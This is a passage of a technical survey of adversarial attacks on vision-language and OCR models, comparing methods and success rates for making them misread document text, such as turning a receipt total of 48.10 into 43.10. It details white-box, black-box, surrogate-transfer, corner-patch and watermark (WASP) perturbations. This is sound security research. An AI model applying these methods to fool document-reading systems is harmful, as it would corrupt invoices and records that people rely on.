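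These experiments show that an attacker with full access can control a VLM's output token by token. They don't measure misreading, because the images were general ones and the targets, such as the name of a machine learning conference, were unrelated to any text in them. Changing one digit in a transcription requires a much smaller shift in the output, but it also leaves the attacker less freedom because the rest of the transcription must stay correct. Wang and colleagues report that longer targets are harder to produce and that the attack transfers poorly between model architectures.

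### Losses on the vision encoder alone

Running gradients through a whole VLM takes a lot of memory, and the token loss requires the attacker to choose a prompt. Both problems disappear if the attacker works only on the vision encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, choose a second image whose content the model should report, and lower the loss

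L = D( v(x′), v(x_target) )

where v is the encoder's output, a long list of numbers, and D is the mean squared difference between two such lists. For an untargeted attack, they instead push v(x′) away from the original output. In the four models they attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

They drew 1,000 random pairs of photographs, ran 50 steps on each, and had a small language model judge whether the VLM's description matched the target photograph. The budgets of 0.05 to 0.20 correspond to about 13 to 51 levels out of 255:

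| Model | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41–47% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26–30% | 99.4–99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9–25% | 94–98% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | about 2% | 93–97% |

The results on Phi-3.5-Vision show most clearly that disrupting a representation is easier than steering it towards a chosen target. The targeted task was hard because the pairs were random, so an attacker might have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp.

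For text, the target image could be the same receipt with 43.10 printed on it. The two encodings would differ mainly around the total, so they would be much closer together than those of a dog and a lamp. But Zini and colleagues used photographs of objects, and their results don't show how well this would work on print. Bringing the encodings closer also doesn't guarantee that the model will misread the total. A perturbation could remove most of the difference and still leave the part that the language model uses to tell an 8 from a 3. The token loss measures the misreading directly, so it is the better choice for an attacker who has the resources to compute it.

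### When only the returned text is visible

An attacker on a paid document service usually has neither gradients nor scores. The pilot study of DeepSeek-OCR that Sun and colleagues published in August 2026 works from the returned string alone. Its loss comes from a similarity ratio between two strings a and b:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

The similarity ρ between two strings depends on M, the total length of their matching blocks, and on the length of each string, written |a| for string a. For 48.10 and 43.10, the matching blocks are "4" and ".10", so M is 4 and ρ is 0.8. An untargeted attack lowers the transcription's similarity to the original transcription. A targeted attack lowers 1 − ρ, where ρ is the transcription's similarity to the chosen text.

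To find out which way to move without gradients, Sun and colleagues add a small random pattern u to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the losses of the two results. If adding the pattern gives the lower loss, the attacker should move that way. Averaging over q random patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [ L(x′ + huᵢ) − L(x′ − huᵢ) ] / 2h · uᵢ

where h sets the size of the trial change. They use four patterns per round, which takes eight queries, plus one to check the updated image. Twenty rounds and one query on the clean page make 181 in all.

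None of the nine English pages in the formal pilot reached the success threshold of 0.05 at a budget of 8/255. The page that fell into a loop came close, with a similarity of 0.0571, but it was one of the model's official demonstration pages, not one of the nine. The targeted runs on Chinese pages didn't change the output. The targeted run that ended early, on a demonstration page, cut the transcription from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

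Part of the difficulty lies in the loss. If a trial pattern lowers the model's confidence in "8" from 99% to 60%, the model still writes "8", so an attacker who sees only the text misses the progress that a white-box attacker would see. Changing a single field also has little effect on the loss for a long page. On a page of 7,775 characters, one wrong digit leaves a similarity of 0.9999, so a targeted attack on that digit begins with a loss of about 0.0001. The relative criterion for success then requires an almost perfect copy of the target page. Saving the image as a JPEG can also erase a faint trial pattern before the model receives it.

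The pilot does not establish how much the search contributed to the failures. Sun and colleagues had not yet finished the comparisons with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, or checked how much the output varies across ten readings of the same clean page. Without these checks, the looping transcription may be due more to a fragile decoder than to a successful search.

### Searching fewer pixels

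A mask could help this kind of attacker because random patterns are a poor guide in a large image. Write g for the true gradient and d for the number of values the attacker may change. If the loss is roughly linear over the trial change, each pair of queries measures uᵢ · g, and the estimate becomes

ĝ ≈ (1/q) Σᵢ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ

The part of ĝ that points along g has a length of about |g|. But each random pattern has a length of about √d, nearly all of it at right angles to g. With q much smaller than d, averaging q patterns leaves ĝ with a total length of about |g|√(d/q). The alignment between the estimate and the true gradient, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore roughly

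cos θ ≈ |g| / ( |g|√(d/q) ) = √(q/d)

An alignment of 1 would be a perfect estimate, and 0 would be no help at all. For the receipt, this gives:

| Editable area | Values (d) | Alignment with 4 patterns | Patterns needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 36,000,000 | 0.0003 | 360,000 |
| Box with margin, 96 × 48 pixels | 13,824 | 0.017 | 138 |
| Exact box, 72 × 24 pixels | 5,184 | 0.028 | 52 |

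Restricting the search to the box and a margin around it improves the alignment 51-fold. An attacker searching the whole photograph would need about 10,400 patterns per round, or 20,800 queries, to match the alignment that four patterns achieve in this region.

This gain depends on the useful gradient lying in the box. If the box contains only a share r of the squared length of the full gradient, the alignment with the full gradient falls to √(rq/d), where d is now the number of values in the box. The box holds 0.04% of the photograph's values, so using it improves the alignment if it contains more than 0.04% of the gradient's squared length. That seems likely when the goal is to change the total, since the box contains its digits. It is less clear for an attack that tries to disrupt the whole transcription, because a box around one word leaves out most of the text.

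A second limitation is that the alignment compares steps of equal overall length, whereas the budget ε limits each pixel separately. If every value moves by the same amount, a step across the photograph is 51 times as long as a step within the box, and this extra length cancels the mask's advantage as long as the loss stays linear. The mask helps when long steps go beyond the range in which the estimate holds. This probably happens in Sun and colleagues' attack, because their learning rate of 0.03 corresponds to 7.65 levels, so the first Adam update can use up nearly the whole budget of 8. A mask should also make the effect of a targeted attack easier to measure, because patterns spread over the page can change other words and hide the effect on the intended one.

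These figures are calculated for an idealised search, not measured. Sun and colleagues list lower-dimensional search as future work and report no run with a mask, while *Omni-Attack* directly compares perturbing boxes with perturbing the whole image.

Older attacks narrowed the search for pixels to change. Guo and colleagues describe Scar, a method from 2020 that flips single pixels between black and white. It first tries places where earlier flips suggest a large effect, and otherwise searches the edges of the characters. Its developers used it to make a cheque-processing system misread the amount.

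Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2025), in *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, tested narrowing on images of formulas. They reduced each character to its skeleton, the line one pixel wide that runs along the middle of its strokes, and searched only there. The model under attack was pix2tex, which converts a picture of a formula into LaTeX code. The loss was the cosine similarity between weighted counts of the symbols in the clean and attacked outputs. On 40 new images, each 50 pixels high, they changed 15, 20 or 25 pixels:

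| Area searched | Output changed (15 / 20 / 25 pixels) | Mean similarity to clean output | Share of characters matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 83% / 83% / 80% | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Character area | 88% / 98% / 98% | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.55 |
| Skeleton | 95% / 98% / 98% | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.31 / 0.30 |

Searching near the characters beat searching the full image on nearly every measure. The evidence for the skeleton is weaker, because it changed more outputs than the character area only at 15 pixels, and the character area gave lower similarity throughout. With 40 images, the gap between 88% and 95% is about three formulas.

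The first measure also counts any change in the LaTeX code as a success, even if the formula's meaning stays the same. Yoshida and colleagues state no limit on how far each pixel may change, so the attack alters few pixels but may change each one by a large amount, unlike an attack with a small ε. Random search did about as well as two more elaborate optimisers, which suggests that the choice of where to search mattered more than the search method.

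Yoshida and colleagues then gave the images to the web version of GPT-4 and checked by hand whether the formula's meaning had changed. The meaning changed in 70% of the attacked images, but also in 28% of the clean ones, where the model misread the formula without any attack. The perturbations seem to transfer to some extent, since the rate rose by 42 percentage points. But they report no comparison with the same number of randomly altered pixels, so part of that rise may come from having specks on small characters at all, rather than from the optimisation.

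## Text-region and whole-image perturbations compared on black-box models

Using a closed model's own answers to search for a perturbation can take hundreds of queries per page, and it achieved little in the pilot on DeepSeek-OCR. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on open surrogate models and hope that it transfers to the closed one. *Omni-Attack*, a CVPR 2026 paper, does this for questions about text in images and varies how much of the image the attacker may change. When the changes were limited to the text region, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 38.5% of cases. When they could cover the whole image, with the same limit on each pixel, it did so in only 1.5%. This is surprising because an attacker allowed to change the whole image could still change only the text region.

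### Computing the change on surrogates

The attack starts with an image, a question and the correct answer. A language model supplies a plausible wrong answer as the target. The attacker then detects text boxes with PaddleOCR and erases each one separately to find which ones a VLM needs for its answer. This takes one query per box, or 40 queries if PaddleOCR draws 40 boxes on the receipt photograph. The method can miss text that appears twice. If the receipt repeated 48.10 beside the card payment, the VLM could still answer from one copy when the other was erased, so neither box would count as relevant.

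The surrogates are three CLIP models, each with an image encoder and a text encoder that give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP doesn't write text, so the attacker can't use a loss on output tokens and needs a caption or picture that represents the wrong answer. According to an unofficial summary of *Omni-Attack* on the site Paper Notes, a short answer such as "Paris" is a weak target by itself, so five language models each describe how the image would look if the wrong answer were right. An image generator turns each description into a picture. To check each description, a language model answers the question from it alone. If the model doesn't give the wrong answer, the attacker has it write a new description.

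In its simplest form, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [ Sᵢ(x′, original) − Sᵢ(x′, target) ]

where Sᵢ is surrogate i's similarity score between the altered image x′ and a description. Lowering L moves the image's vector away from the description of the original and towards that of the target.

The attacker lowers this loss over 1,000 steps with the Adam optimiser. At each step, the attacker gives every surrogate a different random version of the image, such as a crop or a JPEG-compressed copy, and randomly skips parts of the surrogate network. This variation discourages perturbations that work only on one specific input and network. The optimisation does not use the attacked model, or victim.

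### Success rates on text

The success rate covers only questions that the victim answers correctly on the clean image. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and the attack makes it give the chosen wrong answer to 40 of those 160, the rate is 25%. A language model judges whether an answer matches a reference text, ignoring minor differences in formatting. The summary of *Omni-Attack* gives these rates at a budget of 8/255, for text questions from the benchmark OCRBench-v2 and general image questions from MMBench:

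| Victim | Version | Text questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 25.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 24.6% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Open model | 25.3% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No date given | 22.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 4.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4.3% | 13.9% |

The summary attributes the lower rates on text to CLIP's weakness at reading and to the high contrast of printed pages, where fewer pixels have room to change. The task probably matters too, because the general questions are multiple choice and the attacker only has to move the victim model from one listed option to another, whereas a text question requires a particular string. Random noise at 16/255 almost never produced the chosen answer on GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7, so the effect is specific to the computed perturbations.

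The comparison of areas used text questions at the larger budget of 16/255. The second column shows how many pixels each option would cover for the receipt's total:

| Pixels the attacker may change | For the receipt's total | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact box | 1,728 | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| Margin of half the box's shorter side | 4,608 | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin of twice the shorter side | 20,160 | 36.5% | 17.8% |
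| Whole image | 12,000,000 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Half-side margin, boxes checked by hand | 4,608 | 41.0% | 20.3% |

The three automatic boxes performed about equally well. The exact box and the one with a modest margin differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within sampling error. A rate near 38.5% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even if it were measured on all 1,000 of the benchmark's questions, text and general. Correcting the boxes by hand added 2.5 points on GPT-4o and 0.8 on Claude, so mistakes in finding the relevant text weakened the attack only slightly.

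The drop to 1.5% is far too large to be chance, but the rate counts only cases where the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. A whole-image perturbation that made GPT-4o read 48.10 as 18.10 when the target was 43.10 would count as a failure, and the comparison doesn't show how often such misreadings occurred. Perturbing the whole image may therefore work poorly for targeted attacks but still be effective for untargeted ones.

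### Why the whole image should do at least as well

Write B for the set of all perturbations within the text region, W for the set of all whole-image perturbations, and V(δ) for the probability that the victim gives the chosen answer when the attacker adds δ. Both sets have the same budget. The argument that the whole image can't do worse has three premises:

1. Every perturbation in B is also in W.
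2. The attacker maximises V itself.
3. The optimiser finds the best perturbation in whichever set it searches.

It follows that

max V(δ) over W ≥ max V(δ) over B

The experiment found the reverse, so at least one premise is false.

Premise 1 is true by definition, because a whole-image perturbation can leave any part of the image unchanged. Relabeling the successful text-region perturbations as whole-image ones would therefore give 38.5%. The 1.5% figure measures what this procedure finds when it may change every pixel, not the most that whole-image perturbations can achieve.

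Premise 2 is false, because the attacker maximises a similarity score on three CLIP models rather than success on the victim. Suppose one perturbation in the text region raises that score by 0.30 and succeeds on the victim 60% of the time, while another, spread over the page, raises it by 0.45 and succeeds 1% of the time. A perfect optimiser confined to the text region picks the first. Given the whole page, it picks the second because the score is higher, and the success rate falls from 60% to 1%. An attacker with the victim's own gradients, like Pintore and colleagues in their attacks on Donut and Pix2Struct, avoids this problem.

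Premise 3 is also doubtful, because 1,000 steps on a complicated loss may end far from the best solution. The final surrogate scores would help tell these failures apart, but the comparison of areas reports only success rates on the victims. If the optimiser caused the failure, the whole-image runs should end with worse surrogate scores than the text-region runs, whereas they could end with better scores and still fail if the surrogates predicted the victim's behaviour poorly.

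Such scores exist for a different attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of matching an image to a target picture on CLIP surrogates. Matching the two whole images gave the highest similarity to the target but the lowest success on commercial models. Premise 2 therefore fails in practice on ordinary photographs, and probably on text too, but this doesn't explain why the surrogates are so misleading when the attacker can change the whole page.

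### Changes to other content

*Omni-Attack* suggests that, when the region is too large, the optimiser may attack other information in the image. A CLIP encoder reduces the image to one vector, so the loss doesn't depend on where a change occurs. The optimiser can move that vector closer to the one for "a receipt with a total of 43.10" by changing the shop's name, the other prices or the bare table. A victim model that reads the number next to the word TOTAL still gets 48.10. The paper's summary gives the example of a Trader Joe's receipt with Giant Eagle as the target. Adding features of the words "Giant Eagle" elsewhere on the receipt doesn't change the shop's name at the top.

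Older evidence also indicates that a perturbation affects some questions more than others. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes attacks on the main object in a photograph, followed by questions about that object or about something else. With PGD, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78% to 51% on questions about the attacked object and to 64% on other questions. InstructBLIP's fell from 76% to 43% and 56%. Similarly, if an attack on the whole receipt mainly changes the table and the shop's name, a model may still answer a question about the total correctly. But accuracy on the other questions also fell substantially, by 14 points for LLaVA and 20 for InstructBLIP, and the study measured lost accuracy, not whether the models gave answers chosen by the attacker.

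One problem with this explanation is that ε limits each pixel separately, so changing the table uses up none of the budget for the digits. If the loss were linear, the whole-image perturbation would be the text-region perturbation plus changes elsewhere. For success to fall from 38.5% to 1.5%, those additional changes must weaken the attack. They could disturb the victim's reading of the altered digits, or alter the surrogates' response during optimisation so that the digits no longer receive the right changes.

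Setting each whole-image perturbation to zero outside the text region and testing the result on the victim model would distinguish these possibilities. If the success rate rises to nearly 38.5%, the changes elsewhere were cancelling a good attack on the text, but if it stays near zero, the optimiser never found one.

### Letters too small for the surrogates

The low whole-image rate may also be due to how small the letters are when they reach the surrogates. The three CLIP models take square images 336, 378 and 384 pixels wide. At 378, letters 30 pixels high on a page 2,000 pixels high shrink to 5.7 pixels. The receipt's digits, 24 pixels high in a photograph 3,000 pixels high, shrink to 3. The encoders use patches 14 pixels wide, so the whole total, now about 7 by 3 pixels, can fit inside one patch. At that size an 8 and a 3 look almost the same, so the gradient gives the attacker little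 information about how to turn one into the other. The victim model must receive more detail, because the success rate includes only images whose text it reads correctly.

Shrinking the page also restricts the shape of the perturbation. In the first example, each surrogate pixel covers about 28 page pixels. If the resizing program averages those pixels, they all have the same gradient, so the attack changes them by the same amount. The attacker can then make only faint blotches about five pixels wide, which are too coarse to reshape the thin strokes of a 30-pixel letter.

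Letters of 5.7 pixels may still be readable, however, since the VLMs that Vohra and Xu tested could read clean print of about that size, though CLIP models probably read less well. The argument also doesn't apply to large letters, such as those on a sign that fills half the photograph, which remain legible at 378 pixels. If letter size is the main cause, whole-image attacks should work much better on such images than on receipts. Splitting the existing results by letter height would test this.

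Surrogate resolution affects attacks on general images. According to the summary of *Omni-Attack*, replacing the three surrogates with CLIP models that take 224-pixel images lowered the success rate on GPT-4.1 from 71.8% to 56.8%. One of the replacement models also seems to have been trained on different data, so resolution may not account for the whole drop.

Letter size can explain the gap on text only if the surrogates receive larger letters when the attacker can perturb only the text region. They do if the method crops the image, because they then receive an enlarged view of the text and nothing else. If the method only masks the image, the surrogates still receive the shrunken page, with digits as small as in the whole-image attack, so letter size can't explain why one attack works and the other doesn't.

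The supplement to *Omni-Attack* says that pixels outside the region are "masked and not optimized". The unofficial summary says the attacker optimises in the region and pastes the altered patch back into the image, which implies that the region was first cropped out. The supplement's printed algorithm is consistent with cropping, because it contains no mask and would need none if its input were already cropped. It also pads small inputs up to the surrogate's size, as a small text box would require, though a small photograph could need this too. Cropping seems more likely than masking, but these details don't settle the question.

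The same algorithm takes a random crop of its input about half the time, so even the whole-image attack sometimes shows the surrogates a closer view. The heights below show how much each view would matter at 378 pixels:

| What the surrogate receives | 30-pixel letters, page 2,000 pixels high | 24-pixel digits on the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 5.7 pixels | 3.0 pixels |
| Crop of a quarter of the area, same shape | 11.3 pixels | 6.0 pixels |
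| Text region with modest margin, padded | 30 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Text region with modest margin, stretched to a square | 189 pixels | 189 pixels |

The last row is the same for both because the modest margin makes the region twice as high as the letters, so the letters fill half of any square the attacker stretches the region into. A random crop of the receipt usually misses the total entirely because the total covers so little of the photograph.

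If the method does crop, the comparison changes two things at once: cropping removes the other content and enlarges the letters. A control experiment would vary them separately. In half of the runs, the surrogates would receive the shrunken page. In the other half, they would receive the page at full resolution, as overlapping tiles 378 pixels wide, with the same target for every tile. The receipt would need at least 88 tiles, which is slow but possible. Each view would then have one run with a mask around the text and one without:

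| Surrogates' view | Pixels that may change | If other content is the cause | If letter size is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken page | Text region | Succeeds | Fails |
| Shrunken page | Whole image | Fails | Fails |
| Full-resolution tiles | Text region | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Full-resolution tiles | Whole image | Fails | Succeeds |

The first and last rows would show which cause is responsible. Both may well contribute, in which case those rows would give rates between 1.5% and 38.5%.

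### Local views on ordinary photographs

In M-Attack, the attack that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested, the perturbation can already cover more of the image than the surrogates process at each step. At each step, the attacker takes a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the image, enlarges it to full size and moves its vector towards that of a target picture. The crops fall in different places, so the perturbation can spread across the whole image over 300 steps. With a budget of 16/255, Li, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. Most attempts failed when the attacker did not crop the image under attack, but cropping the target picture made little difference.

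So a perturbation doesn't have to stay in a small area to transfer, at least on photographs. Cropping probably helps here by adding variety, which makes it harder to find a perturbation that works only on the surrogates. Legibility can't explain the benefit, because the images were only 224 pixels wide and a crop of half the area enlarges their contents by a factor of only 1.4. Random rotations and shifts also worked fairly well, while random colour changes didn't. But lack of variety is at most part of the problem on text, since the whole-image attack in *Omni-Attack* also used random crops and still failed almost every time.

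Cropping also makes the attack harder to optimise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces M-Attack-V2, finds that the gradients from successive crops are nearly at right angles to each other, so steps based on them tend to pull in unrelated directions. One reason is that a small shift moves parts of the image from one encoder patch to another, which can change the gradient abruptly. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops at each step. The attack's success rate rose from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5. Some of the gain may come from other changes to the attack, but it is still a reason to doubt premise 3, because the earlier optimiser had missed much better perturbations.

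*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGA, an attack that uses a model's attention to choose which regions to change. SAGA first has Qwen3-VL-8B caption the image and records which areas receive the most attention. It then changes 30 regions one at a time, for ten steps each, starting with those that receive the most attention and gradually including others. The test used 1,000 photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, with target captions from unrelated pictures and the same budget of 16/255. SAGA succeeded on 52% of images with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 36% and 22% for M-Attack under the same criterion.

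The choice of region mattered less than these gains suggest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA succeeded on 51.8% of images when it chose regions with high attention, 47.2% when it chose them at random and 46.2% when it chose those with low attention. Using a single region throughout had a larger effect, lowering average success on four models from 49% to 35%, which suggests that a smaller area is not an advantage in itself. It makes sense that a small area hurts captioning, which depends on the whole scene, but suits questions about a total, whose answers depend on a few digits.

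SAGA's analysis of attention also offers a possible mechanism for the failure on text. Suppose a region holds a share m of the model's attention and a perturbation within it reduces that share by Δ. If the raw attention scores elsewhere stay the same, another region with average attention a gains about

a · Δ / (1 − m)

With m = 0.40 and Δ = 0.10, every other region gains about 17% of what it had. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.41, so the formula is only a rough guide. Kwak and colleagues found no such pattern when the perturbation was not confined to that region, and attention to other important regions could fall as well. On a receipt, changes all over the page might likewise draw the surrogates' attention away from the total and weaken the gradient on its digits, but no experiment here tests that on text.

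The high success rates on photographs are also weak evidence that the attacks change how models read text. All three attacks target an image's general content, so a caption can match the target closely enough even when the model still reads the original text. In one example from *Omni-Attack*, the attacker tried to turn a memorial plaque into a freight car. The victim model described a graffiti-covered freight car, but also a panel with text about a church and its history, including names and dates. Earlier criteria would have counted this as a success. Li, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the similarity between two captions exceeds 0.3, and only 13% of the captions from GPT-4o contained all the target's keywords. On the general multiple-choice questions, the summary of *Omni-Attack* gives M-Attack a success rate of 2.8% on GPT-4.1 at 8/255, compared with the 82% that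 Li, Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-4o at the same budget. The models and tasks differ, but a gap this large shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined.

### Age of the models

The comparison between text regions and whole images used two old models, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest closed model in the wider text test is GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Vendors have since changed their models and the image sizes they accept, and either change could affect how well a perturbation transfers. Attacks on photographs also transfer to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so transfer is not limited to models from 2024, but those results include no success rate for misread text.

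The August 2026 pilot on DeepSeek-OCR is more recent, but it can't update the comparison because it uses no surrogate and always allows changes to the whole page. Sun and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously attacked a generative OCR model using only the text it returned. Running their search on the same pages with and without a mask would compare text-region and whole-page changes without a surrogate, and so without the mismatch that undermines premise 2.

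## Changing what is read without touching the text

An attacker who can compute gradients through the attacked model can make it give wrong answers about a page's text by changing pixels elsewhere, such as a square in the corner of an invoice or a watermark in the blank parts of a page. In *Omni-Attack*, perturbing the text region often worked and perturbing the whole image almost never did, but the attacker had to work through surrogate models.

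### A square in the corner of an invoice

Pintore and colleagues attacked two small document models, Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million), using 1,000 real invoices with five questions each. The attacker knows the model's weights, the question and the correct answer. That is a lot to know, but both models are public, and a company's invoice software may well ask the same question about every document.

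In one version of the attack, the attacker may change the whole page. In the other, the attacker may change only a square patch in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. This patch covers about 1.6% of an A4 page. Its pixels may change by up to 96 levels, while the whole-page limit is 8 levels for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. Changing every pixel in the patch by 96 levels averages out to only 1.5 levels over the page, about a fifth of the whole-page limit for Pix2Struct and a twentieth of the limit for Donut.

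The attack on Pix2Struct minimises the usual negative log probability of the target answer. On Donut, this loss stopped improving before the model gave the target answers. Pintore and colleagues therefore used the average gap between each target token's score, or logit, and the highest score at its position. Beerens and Higham's most successful attack on TrOCR uses the same gaps but sums them.

To let gradients reach the page, Pintore and colleagues rewrote each model's resizing and normalisation steps in differentiable form. They rounded the image to whole pixel values after every step, saved the result as a file and tested it on the unmodified public model. They report the success rates as curves and describe them in approximate terms:

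| Model and area | Largest change per pixel | Steps | Success with one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, whole page | 8 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct, corner patch | 96 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| Donut, whole page | 32 | 100 | Just below 80% |
| Donut, corner patch | 96 | 100 | Below 20% |

These figures are strict, since an attack succeeds only if the model's answer exactly matches the one the attacker chose. The study doesn't report how often the patch overlapped printed text, and invoices sometimes have a page number or a total near that corner. But for overlap to explain the Pix2Struct result, nearly all 1,000 invoices would need to have their answers printed inside the same 1.6% of the page.

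The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "Unclear", "Retry" and "No Answer". A model can answer "Unclear" without mistaking an 8 for a 3, so the experiment shows that an attack can control a model's answers about text, but it doesn't directly show that the model misreads characters. Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any string, including false amounts of money, but they did not test amounts.

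Controlling several answers at once was harder. An attack on two to five questions counted as a success only if every answer matched its target. The success rate on Pix2Struct fell gradually as the number of questions grew, but on Donut it was already close to zero with two questions. On both models, attacks limited to a patch did worse than attacks on the whole page.

Pintore and colleagues also tested an untargeted version, which they call denial of answer. It takes a single step that raises the loss on the correct answers, and any answer other than the correct one counts as a success. With one question, the success rate was high, and perturbing only the patch worked about as well as perturbing the whole page. These results are weaker evidence than the targeted ones because both models made many mistakes on these invoices without any attack. An exactly correct answer has an ANLS score of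 1, so the models' average scores on clean invoices mean that at most 51% of Pix2Struct's answers and 41% of Donut's were exactly correct. Unless the test left out questions that the models already got wrong, about half or more of the successes needed no perturbation. It is also unclear how a single step could have changed Donut's correct answers, because the score-comparing loss used on Donut is zero, with no gradient, wherever the model already answers correctly.

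The same low scores make the figures for collateral damage hard to interpret. Pintore and colleagues define this as the share of the other answers on the page that are wrong, and report that it stayed low. By that definition, it could not be much below half even on clean invoices. The curves probably show changes from the models' earlier answers, in which case the attack did not change most other answers. The attack also depended on the question. Averaging the loss over several questions did not make the perturbation work on questions the attacker had left out.

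### Noise inside a watermark

An attacker who doesn't know the question can try to damage the model's representation of the whole page. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) do this with WASP, which hides the perturbation in a visible watermark. FAWA had already used watermarks against an OCR program, but WASP attacks VLMs and uses neither questions nor answers.

The attacker stamps the word "confidential" across the page many times, in 24-pixel letters at a 45-degree angle and 30% opacity. The strokes cover about 8% of the page. The attacker may then change only the pixels inside the strokes, by up to ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 127 levels out of 255. A white paper pixel with a value of 250 becomes 175 under the plain watermark, and the attack can then move it anywhere from about 48 to 255. The strokes stay in place but become mottled.

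To measure the damage, Han and colleagues compare each visual token's vector on the clean page, zᵢ, with its vector on the attacked page, z′ᵢ:

ℓᵢ = max( 0, cos(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) )

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the average of ℓᵢ over all tokens disrupts the page, but a low average can hide a few intact regions. Suppose 90 tokens of blank paper have reached 0 and 10 tokens of text are still at 0.8. The average is only 0.08, although the text is nearly undamaged. Han and colleagues therefore divide the tokens into R groups, average ℓᵢ within each group to get sᵣ, and combine the groups so that the least damaged ones dominate:

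L = (1/β) log( (1/R) Σᵣ exp(β sᵣ) )

With β = 10 and the paper and the text as two groups, the loss in this example is 0.73 instead of 0.08. For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups follow the page's layout, so a short paragraph can be its own group. InternVL2.5 cuts the page into tiles, and each tile is a group. Grouping raised the success rate by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.2 on InternVL2.5.

The attack takes 250 steps with the Adam optimiser, which averaged about 17 minutes per page for Qwen and 8 for InternVL. Han and colleagues then asked 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages from DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page, and a language model judged whether the new answer was wrong, off-topic or missing:

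| Page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Random noise in the strokes | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% |

On TextVQA, a benchmark of photographs that contain text, WASP succeeded on 58% of questions with Qwen and 56% with InternVL. Random noise succeeded on 6% and 8%, though it had about the same overall strength as the optimised perturbation and occupied the same pixels. Covering some of the text and adding noise therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

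Most of the wrong answers were far from the right ones. Qwen's ANLS fell from 0.93 to 0.03, and in one example the model answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the figure on the page was 26,761. The attack disrupted the answers wholesale, which is very different from changing a single digit in a controlled way, such as turning 48.10 into 43.10.

Qwen's failure is more surprising because ordinary watermarks hardly affect it. In *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stamped pages with unoptimised marks covering 10% to 80% of the area. Across document types and positions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by at most 7% of its original value, while that of InternVL2.5-8B fell by up to 36%. WASP, however, affected Qwen more than InternVL. Robustness to ordinary watermarks may therefore not extend to optimised ones.

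People could still read the attacked pages. Fifteen volunteers each rated 200 page images for Han and colleagues, with zooming allowed and no indication of which pages had been attacked. They judged whether they could clearly read all the original text, numbers and symbols, and whether they could read at least one complete copy of the watermark:

| Page | All original text readable | Watermark readable |
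|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | – |
| Plain watermark | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| WASP against Qwen | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| WASP against InternVL | 97.6% | 94.3% |

Each percentage comes from 750 ratings. The volunteers didn't have to type out what they read, so a confident misreading of one digit would have gone unnoticed. Boucher and colleagues' retyping test was stricter in this respect. Still, a rise of less than one percentage point in the share of pages rated not fully readable cannot explain a model's failure on 97% of questions.

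### Moving the watermark off the text

A watermark repeated across the page overlaps both the text and the background, so the main experiment doesn't show whether the attack needs to touch the text. Han and colleagues tested this on 200 pages with 894 questions. They made two versions of each page, with the same number of watermark copies and the same stroke area. They placed the copies on text wherever possible in one version and on the background in the other, and optimised each version separately for 300 steps.

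In the text version, 51.5% of the stroke area fell inside blocks of text, and the strokes covered about 26% of the dark pixels there. In the background version, these figures were 1.4% and 1.3%. The success rates were:

| Model | Strokes placed on | Random noise | WASP |
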